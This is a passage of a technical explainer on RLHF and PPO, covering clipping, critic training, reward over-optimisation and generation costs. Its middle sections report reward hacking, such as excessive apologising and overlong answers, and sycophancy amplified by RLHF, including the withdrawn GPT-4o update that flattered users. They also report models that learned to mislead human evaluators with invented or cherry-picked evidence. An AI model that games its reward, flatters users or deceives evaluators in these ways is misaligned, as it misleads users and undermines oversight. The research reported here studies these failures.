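The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. Generating a batch is slow, so PPO can reuse it for several updates. After the first of these, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. For each token, the program tracks how far its probability has moved:

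ρ_t = π_new(y_t) / π_old(y_t)

The program stores the old policy's log-probabilities for the tokens in the batch and compares the new ones with them, so it doesn't need a fifth model. The ratio of new to old probabilities starts at 1 in every iteration.

PPO then maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. For a token with an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped term is 1.5 × 2 = 3, the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and the objective takes the smaller. Small changes in the ratio leave the objective at 2.4, so its gradient is zero and the token no longer contributes to the policy update.

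| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Raises the token's probability |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Lowers the token's probability |

The gradient becomes zero only when a token's probability has already moved far enough in the right direction. If a good token has become less likely, or a bad one more likely, the full gradient still applies.

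Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version of a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new policies did slightly worse, averaging 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. The networks were tiny by language-model standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units each.

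The ratio can still move past the clipping limits, because all tokens share the same weights and an update driven by other tokens can push a clipped token's probability further. When Hugging Face recorded the start of a run with OpenAI's original code, ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.23, slightly outside both limits.

Clipping also can't replace the KL penalty. It compares the policy only with the one that generated the current batch, so small updates can add up to a large change over hundreds of iterations. The KL penalty discourages that change because it is measured against a fixed reference model.

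### Updating the critic

The critic learns by ordinary regression. Its loss is the average of

(V(s_t) − G_t)², where G_t = A_t + V_old(s_t)

The target G_t is the advantage plus the critic's earlier prediction. In the example, the targets are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.34, and the earlier predictions were 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30. The update therefore raises all three predictions, the second one most.

Many implementations clip this loss too. They limit how far each prediction can move from its old value, usually to 0.2, and use whichever prediction, clipped or unclipped, gives the larger error.

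The critic has to keep training because, as *TPPO* (2026) explains, its target changes whenever the policy does. If the policy improved and the critic stayed the same, ordinary responses would keep scoring higher than the critic predicted, and training would reinforce them even when they were no better than the policy's new average.

### The dependency graph

The table shows what each model does in one iteration.

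| Model | Work | Data it needs | Data it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates, then trains | Prompts, then advantages and old log-probabilities | Responses and the log-probability of each token |
| Reward model | Forward pass only | Prompts and finished responses | One score per response |
| Reference model | Forward pass only | Prompts and finished responses | One log-probability per token |
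| Critic | Forward pass, then trains | Prompts and finished responses, then targets | One value per token |

The three scoring models can't produce their final numbers until a response is complete, but none of them uses another's output, so they can run at the same time. The program uses all three sets of numbers to compute the advantages, after which the policy and the critic can also train at the same time. In standard PPO, the next batch can't start until the policy has been updated.

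Whether models run in parallel depends on the hardware. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 122 billion weights alongside a critic of the same size. Both used the same GPUs, so they trained one at a time. The critic trained first, and the program kept the critic's predictions from before the update so that the update would not change the policy's advantages.

Most of the data in the table is small. For 512 responses of 500 tokens each, one number per token comes to 256,000 numbers, or about a megabyte at four bytes each. Moving the data is difficult because each model may be spread over many GPUs. Sheng and colleagues describe each step in the graph as a distributed program, and each connection as a transfer between groups of GPUs that may divide their work differently. The policy's updated weights, which are far larger than the scores, also have to reach the software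 that generates the next batch.

### Details that can spoil a run

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details in their reproduction. Hugging Face had compiled a similar list about five months earlier from the code that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 on human preferences. Many mistakes in these details don't crash the program, and the reward may keep rising despite them.

Programs process responses in batches and fill out the shorter ones with a padding token. A common mistake is to reuse the end-of-text token for this. The training code excludes padding from the loss, so it also excludes the genuine end-of-text tokens, and the model may never learn to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their final models reliably ended their summaries.

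The reward model has learned to give scores only at the end-of-text token, so it can't reliably score a response that reaches the length limit without one. Huang and colleagues gave such responses a fixed score of −1, which also encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

The −1 penalizes failing to stop only if finished responses usually score higher. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scores, so a reward model could easily give ordinary summaries about −5, and responses that failed to stop would then score higher than finished ones. Huang and colleagues prevented this by setting the average score for human-written summaries to zero, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT. Some finished summaries can still score below −1, such as one from an SFT model that their largest reward model scored at −3.4.

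The probability ratio is sensitive to small mismatches. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, so the same token gets a slightly different probability each time and ratios differ from 1 before any update. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the policy's choices are, also changes the probabilities, so the training code has to apply the same temperature as the generation code. In an informal test, Hugging Face found that leaving the temperature out made the KL divergence rise faster than expected and performance get worse.

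Even the choice of programming library can affect training. Adam, a widely used method for updating weights, includes a small constant to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. PyTorch and TensorFlow apply this constant differently, so the same setting produces larger early updates in PyTorch. When Hugging Face moved OpenAI's code from TensorFlow to PyTorch, clipping took effect 4.4 times as often and the largest ratio rose from 1.23 to 1.81. The effect was worse for a larger model. Copying TensorFlow's formula removed most of the difference.

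Programs also usually rescale the advantages within each batch by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a step that Huang and colleagues call whitening. If the three-token response were the whole batch, the average advantage would be about 0.15. The token "would" has an advantage of 0.04, which whitening would turn negative, so training would make that token less likely. Huang and colleagues also tried rescaling the rewards, which produced shorter summaries. GPT-3.5 judged these worse, but the difference largely disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length.

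The right settings depend on the task. The table compares Huang and colleagues' settings with those that *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) used for difficult programming problems.

| Setting | Reddit summaries, 2024 | Programming problems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Reward model | Automatic scoring |
| Responses per batch | 512 | 512 |
| Longest response | 53 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
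| Policy updates per batch | 4 | 1 |
| Clip range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| λ | 0.95 | 1 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05, in the reward | 0.001, in the policy's loss |
| Policy learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |

With one policy update per batch, the ratio is 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping has essentially no effect. Zhou and colleagues relied on the critic rather than clipping for stability.

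### Keeping the critic accurate

Much recent research on stabilising PPO focuses on the critic. Most of it uses verifiable rewards, such as checking the answer to a maths problem, and some of it switches off the KL penalty. The problems found in this work may be less severe in classic RLHF, where responses are often shorter.

Huang and colleagues started their critic as a copy of the reward model, which can make the first updates more useful. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that the same choice can ruin training on long chains of reasoning. A reward model tends to give low scores to incomplete text, so a critic copied from it predicts more reward as a response gets longer, and every token seems to improve the response. These errors add up over the rest of the response, so the earliest tokens get the largest advantages. In their experiments,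 responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

To remedy this, Yuan and colleagues trained the critic on responses from a fixed SFT model before changing the policy. They also used different values of λ for the two models. When λ is 0.95, the final reward loses 5% of its direct effect with each step back through the response. About 7% of it reaches the start of a 53-token summary, but less than a billionth reaches the start of a 500-token answer. They suggest setting λ to 1 for the critic's targets, so that the reward reaches every token in full, and keeping 0.95 for the policy to limit noise. The two changes raised PPO's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 5.6 to 49.0.

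Yang and colleagues also trained their critic in advance. They measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than a constant, and negative for anything worse. Their pretrained critic settled between 0.71 and 0.86, while a critic without advance training started at −33.6 in an earlier run. The runs differed in their tasks and rewards, so advance training may not account for the whole gap. A better critic doesn't guarantee a better policy. In tests on a smaller model, a higher learning rate for the critic raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the policy's reward stayed flat.

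A critic can predict the overall result well and still give poor guidance about individual tokens. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) stopped responses at various points, had the policy finish each one several times, and averaged the results to estimate the chance of success from each point. That chance often rose or fell sharply within a response, while the critic's predictions barely changed.

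One cause that they identify lies in the loss. With λ at 1 and a single reward R at the end, every position in a response has the same target, and the loss splits into two parts:

average of (V_t − R)² = (average V − R)² + variance of V within the response

Suppose R is 1 and the critic predicts 0.2 at one position and 0.8 at another. The mean squared error is (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.34. Predicting 0.5 at both would give 0.25, even if the response improved halfway through. Accurate prediction is still possible, because the true averages minimise the total loss given enough responses. But neighbouring positions share almost all their text and produce similar updates, which also tends to even out the predictions.

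Li and colleagues therefore trained the critic on only three widely spaced positions per response. On a model with 4 billion weights, this reduced the critic's errors by 36% at 30% of the way through a response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The policies also did better on mathematics and other reasoning tests.

Unfinished responses also cause problems for the critic. Many developers leave these responses out of training because the scores they receive are unreliable. Zhou and colleagues found that when they were left out of both the policy's and the critic's training, the average reward of finished responses rose, but almost every response eventually reached the length limit. The critic had learned to predict reward only from finished responses, so nothing discouraged the policy from writing overlong ones.

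Keeping unfinished responses in the critic's training, while still leaving them out of the policy's, worked better, but two of three such runs on the programming task collapsed. None of three runs collapsed when Zhou and colleagues also gave less weight to prompts with very variable rewards and split each batch into smaller groups for the critic's updates.

These studies mostly assume that more precise credit is better. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes PPO's token-level credit as approximate, though finer than in methods that give every token in a response the same credit. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that too much precision can do harm when learning from human preferences. People judge whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, and seldom judge individual tokens, so dividing a noisy score too finely can magnify the noise.

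Chen and colleagues replace each sentence in a response with alternatives to see how the reward changes, divide the reward among the sentences, and then divide each sentence's share among its tokens. They report more stable training, with responses that match human preferences about as well as those from competing methods.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a more powerful critic that writes out its reasoning before it predicts a value. This would add more token-by-token generation to the loop, whereas an ordinary critic computes its values for a whole response in one forward pass. Critics are already difficult and expensive to train at this scale, and many developers have switched to methods that don't use one.

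## What happens when the reward model is optimised too hard

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so it scores some responses higher than people would. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, including these overrated ones. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better response. With more training, the policy produces more overrated responses, and the score can keep rising while quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

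A small example, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows how this can happen even when the reward model is right about nearly everything the policy writes at first. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality, plus 0.4 for an irrelevant feature that only the worst answer has, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table shows the ideal policy for the RLHF objective at two strengths of the KL penalty.

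| KL coefficient β | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With a moderate penalty, training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, but if the penalty is weak, the model ends up mostly giving the bad answer. Checking typical responses before training would probably have missed the problem, because only one in 50 was bad.

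### The gold reward model experiment

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the humans with InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model, a "gold" model whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they trained a policy against each proxy using PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

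The gold score rose and then fell, closely following the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the KL coefficient). α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly errors in the proxy reduce them. Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α hardly depended on size.

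With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, so the curve peaks when log d = α/β − 1. Here that value is 1.5, which puts the peak at a d of about 4.5. The proxy's score would keep rising roughly in proportion to d over the same range. If a larger proxy reduced β to 0.3, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106, and the best gold reward would rise from 1.8 to 3.1.

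Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, half of any increase in score would be real and quality would never decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error is harmless because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always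 better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

The experiment can measure only the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from. Gao and colleagues note that real labels may also differ from what people want. The gold and proxy models were both GPT-3-style networks, so they may share errors that people would notice.

### What later experiments added

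Too much optimisation also degrades models trained without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits results from direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

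√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the initial policy brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the comparisons raises log M by only 0.7. Ignoring constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by about 40%.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of up to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, and plain log M explained 99.0%. The exact formula is therefore uncertain, but both fitted far better than M or its square root, which supports the broader finding of sharply diminishing returns. They selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so the KL figures may not carry over to PPO. Gao and colleagues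 found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than selection does for the same improvement.

Reward models trained on real human preferences have similar weaknesses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models in each set were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 responses was best. Training a policy against one of the models increased the disagreement between them.

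### Long answers and agreeable answers

Reward hacking can be crude. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy kept apologising until training collapsed. Excess length and flattery are harder to deal with, because people sometimes want a longer or more supportive answer.

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that longer responses accounted for much of the increase in reward in three RLHF settings. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning. They traced the problem mainly to reward models that had learned a bias towards length from the preference data. It is hard to say how much of that bias developers should remove, because people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them (*Bias Fitting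 to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, 2025).

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that training increases sycophancy when the sycophantic responses a model already produces tend to earn higher rewards than its corrections. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time before training, and agreeing always earns 0.5 more reward than correcting the user. The ideal policy then agrees 29% of the time with a KL coefficient of 1, and 97% of the time with a coefficient of 0.1.

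They tested how often this condition holds using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest.

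Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example above, this penalty is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage. Applying it requires a program that can detect agreement with a false belief, and the policy could learn to exploit that program's errors too. The researchers did not test the penalty in training.

### The GPT-4o update

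In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions in response on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

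OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. The cause therefore seems to have been a change in the mix of rewards rather than training too long against a fixed reward model. The result was similar, since the model got better at winning approval while its answers got worse.

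The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the release, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive user feedback. That feedback was weak evidence of safety, because if users tend to reward agreement, they will also tend to favour an overly agreeable model in a trial.

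OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good.

### When people can't check the answer

A reward model that copied human judgement perfectly would still reward mistakes that people don't notice. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separate problems that better practice could solve, such as evaluators' carelessness and tiredness, from those that RLHF can't fully solve, such as work that is too hard for people to evaluate. They cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

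Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model fitted to public chatbot comparisons. People had three minutes to judge each answer. After RLHF, they accepted the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy had barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 47% of its answers before training and 70% after.

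The trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions, though nobody had set out to train them to mislead. The experiment used small models and strict time limits, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but labelers paid by the task also have reason to hurry.

### One score for people who disagree

Sometimes labelers disagree because they want different things, and a single reward model treats this as noise. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one. A Bradley-Terry reward model will score the blunt answer about 0.4 higher. If the two answers start out equally likely and the KL coefficient is 1, the optimal policy gives the blunt answer 60% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.1, it gives the blunt answer 98% of the time.

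Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Casper and colleagues give an example in which one option is always worth 1, while another is worth 10 in 40% of cases and appears worthless in the rest. The first wins 60% of comparisons, even though the second is worth 4 on average.

Collecting more pairwise comparisons doesn't solve this. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that such comparisons can't reveal which groups of people hold which preferences, and that finding out requires rankings of at least three responses. InstructGPT's labelers produced such rankings, but its reward model learned from them as separate pairs.

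In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) used written answers from 1,500 people across 75 countries to examine how much people's wishes vary. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Even those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as citing sources, relying on experts or including unpopular views. People disagreed outright about safety restrictions and about how human an AI should seem. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction that a choice between two responses can't express.

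These were short answers from English-speaking crowdworkers, so people may care about values they didn't think to mention. Two researchers who independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately. The results still make it hard to see how one reward model could satisfy everyone. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

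Casper and colleagues list possible remedies, including modelling labelers separately and adapting models to individual users. These would help with differences in taste, but someone would still have to decide which requests a model should refuse for everyone.

### Ways to limit the damage

The KL penalty is the standard defence, but it may help less than its place in the objective suggests. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty made the policy stop sooner, much like ending training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Developers also have to choose the penalty without seeing the gold reward, so they can't easily tell where it peaks.

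A second defence is to combine several reward models. If one overrates an off-topic response and four do not, taking the median removes the error. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of five beat single reward models, especially when each member came from a separate pretraining run. But all five could share a bias. Policies trained to be helpful still overused formulaic layouts, and those trained to summarise well still wrote too much. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. Adding members brings the combined score closer to the average for such models, which does not help if that average is wrong.

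Collecting fresh comparisons addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model then trains on the responses the policy currently produces. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming each round starts a new curve with the same constants. With the constants used earlier, moving a distance of 8 in one round gives a gold reward of 1.35, while four rounds of 2 give a total of 4 × 1.45, or about 5.8.

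Repeating RLHF over several rounds probably won't eliminate over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and simulated labelers. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and most of their methods improved little after the third. The most reliable approach was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from the SFT model. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version were hard to recover.

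Collecting new comparisons doesn't help when people keep making the same mistakes, so some of the effort has to go into helping them judge better. The obvious first step is to give them more time and second opinions. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, but such labels cost several times as much. Automatic detection is less promising so far. Wen and colleagues tried a method that uses a model's internal activations and had been almost perfect at spotting flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. It did no better than chance on the misleading answers that arose from ordinary RLHF.

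### The cost of keeping the reward model current

These defences require developers to repeat the training pipeline. In each round, they sample responses from the newest policy, wait for people to compare them, retrain the reward model and run reinforcement learning again. Wolf and colleagues' most reliable approach also takes a lot of computation. It trains the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, so four rounds involve processing ten batches (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) instead of four. It also restarts the policy each round, which requires four complete reinforcement learning runs, although only the last one produces the final model.

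Casper and colleagues explain that collecting new labels too often wastes information in the existing ones, while waiting too long lets the policy move into areas where the reward model is unreliable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model during reinforcement learning, using the policy's internal activations. This reduces reliance on a fixed reward model but adds training work, since in classic RLHF the reward model only scores responses at this stage.

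Combining five reward models with 6 billion weights each, at two bytes per weight, takes 60 gigabytes of memory instead of the 12 needed for one, and all five have to score every response. The combination worked best when each model had its own pretraining run, but that would take far more compute for large models.

Labeling also needs constant supervision. Casper and colleagues note that paying people per example encourages them to cut corners, that some may pass the work to a chatbot, and that a malicious labeler could plant harmful preferences. To encourage care, Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. Developers can do this only for questions with known answers, where they need human judgement least. Screening labelers for agreement with the researchers improves consistency, but it also filters out people with different values.

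Finally, developers need evidence of quality that doesn't come from the reward model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that reward and KL divergence, the two curves teams usually watch, can look healthy while quality declines. It also says that teams often skip a separate evaluation or leave it until the end of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends fresh human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

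Small declines take many human comparisons to detect. When two models are about equally good, 1,000 comparisons give a win rate with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes nearly 10,000 comparisons, or about 500 hours of work at three minutes each. Using a second reward model to compare outputs takes less human work, but it may make the same errors as the first. Testing the reward model itself takes even longer than human comparisons, because the usual method is to train a policy against it, which requires another reinforcement learning run, and then have people judge the results.

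## Why generating responses takes most of the time

Developers repeat reinforcement learning for each new reward model, and generating responses takes most of the time in each run. Training requires more arithmetic per token, but generation uses GPUs inefficiently, and a few very long responses can delay the whole system.

### One token at a time

A GPU has to read each weight from memory before using it, and an ordinary model uses all its weights to generate each token. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. A GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second therefore needs at least 7 milliseconds per token, or at least 112 seconds for a response of 16,000 tokens.

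The arithmetic is much quicker. Generating each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 14 billion operations. A GPU capable of 300 trillion operations per second could finish them in about 0.05 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units sit idle for more than 99% of the step.

A larger batch uses the GPU more efficiently because all its responses share each reading of the weights. In this example, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading only with about 150 responses in the batch. *Optimizing RLHF Training for Large Language Models with Stage Fusion* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the time per step stays almost constant until the batch saturates the GPU, which typically takes a few hundred responses.

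Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, measured how generating many responses at once affects speed. They ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on eight Nvidia A40 GPUs, splitting each copy between two GPUs. A single response took 15.37 milliseconds per token. With 128 responses shared among four copies, each step added one token to every response and took 24.41 milliseconds. Each copy therefore generated 32 tokens in 1.6 times the time needed for one.

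Scoring and training process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. For the 16,000-token response, a forward pass at the GPU's full speed would take about 0.75 seconds, and a forward and backward pass about 2.2 seconds. (These figures leave out attention, the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones.)

If 150 such responses could stay in progress from start to finish, generation would be efficient too. The GPU would write them all in about 112 seconds, whereas training on them would take more than 300. The KV cache is one obstacle. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each, the cache takes up

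2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.5 megabytes per token

The first 2 is there because the cache stores both a key and a value. A 16,000-token response needs about 8.4 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte GPU has room for the weights and only seven such responses. Reading each full cache also adds about 4 milliseconds to every step. Many newer models store a quarter as much or less, which reduces both memory use and reading time. Generation is also slow because responses finish at very different times.

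### How large a share generation takes

Published figures for generation's share of the time in an iteration range from about half to over 90%. The highest come from the developers of OpenRLHF, an open-source training framework. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share is often over 90%, while the framework's documentation, *Architecture Foundation*, gives roughly 80%. Both are general figures for a wide range of uses.

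Measurements on particular workloads are mostly lower. Zhao and colleagues found shares between 64% and 82% with a batch of 128 maths problems, and the share rose as they allowed longer responses. In their survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues measured 49% on a workload with fairly short responses and 58% on a version with longer reasoning.

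Response length explains much of the variation in the share of time spent generating. Training time depends on the total number of tokens, while generation time depends heavily on the longest response. Raising the length limit can double the longest response while adding little to the total number of tokens.

Most of these measurements come from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no critic. Many also use automatic checks as rewards. Classic RLHF runs more models after generation, so generation would probably take a smaller share of the time for responses of the same length.

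The share of each iteration spent on generation limits the gain from faster generation. Doubling generation speed makes the whole iteration 1.67 times as fast if generation takes 80% of the time, but only 1.33 times as fast if it takes 50%.

### The long tail

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, 10.85% of the model's responses exceeded 8,000 tokens and 2.18% exceeded 16,000. A batch of 128 would contain an average of 2.8 responses over 16,000 tokens. If response lengths are independent, about 94% of batches would contain at least one.

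As shorter responses finish, fewer responses share each reading of the model's weights. With responses limited to 16,000 tokens, each GPU averaged 13.71 trillion operations per second while most of the batch was still in progress, but only 0.11 trillion near the end. Across the length limits tested, only one response was still in progress for between 46% and 82% of generation time.

In ordinary chat, too, a few responses are far longer than the rest. Zhong and colleagues found in a million conversations with various chatbots that the longest 0.1% of responses were more than ten times the median length. A batch of 1,000 responses has about a 63% chance of containing at least one that long. When the researchers trained a company's own model with RLHF, the longest responses took more than half of generation time. Raising the length limit affected fewer than 1% of responses but made iterations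 much longer.

Adding more GPUs speeds up generation only a little. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports that doubling them gives a speedup of at most 1.2 times, because decoding can't use the extra arithmetic capacity. More copies of the model can divide up the other responses, but the model still has to generate the last one token by token.

Better scheduling doesn't help much either. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) tested a scheduler that was given the exact length of every response in advance, which no real scheduler could know. Generation took 89.8 seconds, compared with 90.0 when the system assigned responses to groups of processors in rotation. The longest response took nearly as long as the whole stage, so no initial assignment could have made the stage much shorter.

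Engineers can give the idle GPUs other work, speed up the longest response, or stop it early. They can also train on responses from an older policy instead of waiting, but then the training is no longer on-policy.

### Inference engines

Most recent systems generate responses with an inference engine, which is software developed to serve language models to many users at once. Two common ones are vLLM and SGLang.

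An engine's main job is to keep as many responses in progress as possible. A simple program reserves enough memory for every response to reach the maximum length, and much of that space stays empty. vLLM instead adds small blocks to the KV cache as a response grows, which Hu and colleagues say cuts wasted memory to less than 4%. vLLM also refills the batch continuously, so a new prompt can replace a finished response while the others are still being generated.

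Hu and colleagues compared OpenRLHF, which uses vLLM, with an earlier framework, DeepSpeed-Chat. PPO training on 1,024 prompts took 237 seconds with OpenRLHF and 855 seconds with DeepSpeed-Chat, a 3.6-fold difference. Hu and colleagues credit both vLLM and the software that distributes work among GPUs, so the test doesn't isolate vLLM's contribution. OpenRLHF was also faster than verl, the open-source version of Sheng and colleagues' HybridFlow, but by a smaller factor, averaging between 1.22 and 1.68 depending on model size.

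Continuous refilling stops helping once no prompts are waiting, which is when the long tail begins. Using a separate engine can also affect training. Gholipour and colleagues warn in their survey that the engine and the training software may give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights, because they do the arithmetic differently. The mismatch distorts PPO's probability ratio much as dropout does.

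Storing the 7-billion-weight model at a lower numerical precision of one byte per weight would halve the minimum time per token to 3.5 milliseconds. But it would also increase the slight mismatch between the model that writes the responses and the model in training, so developers who do this usually add a correction.

### Scoring while the last responses finish

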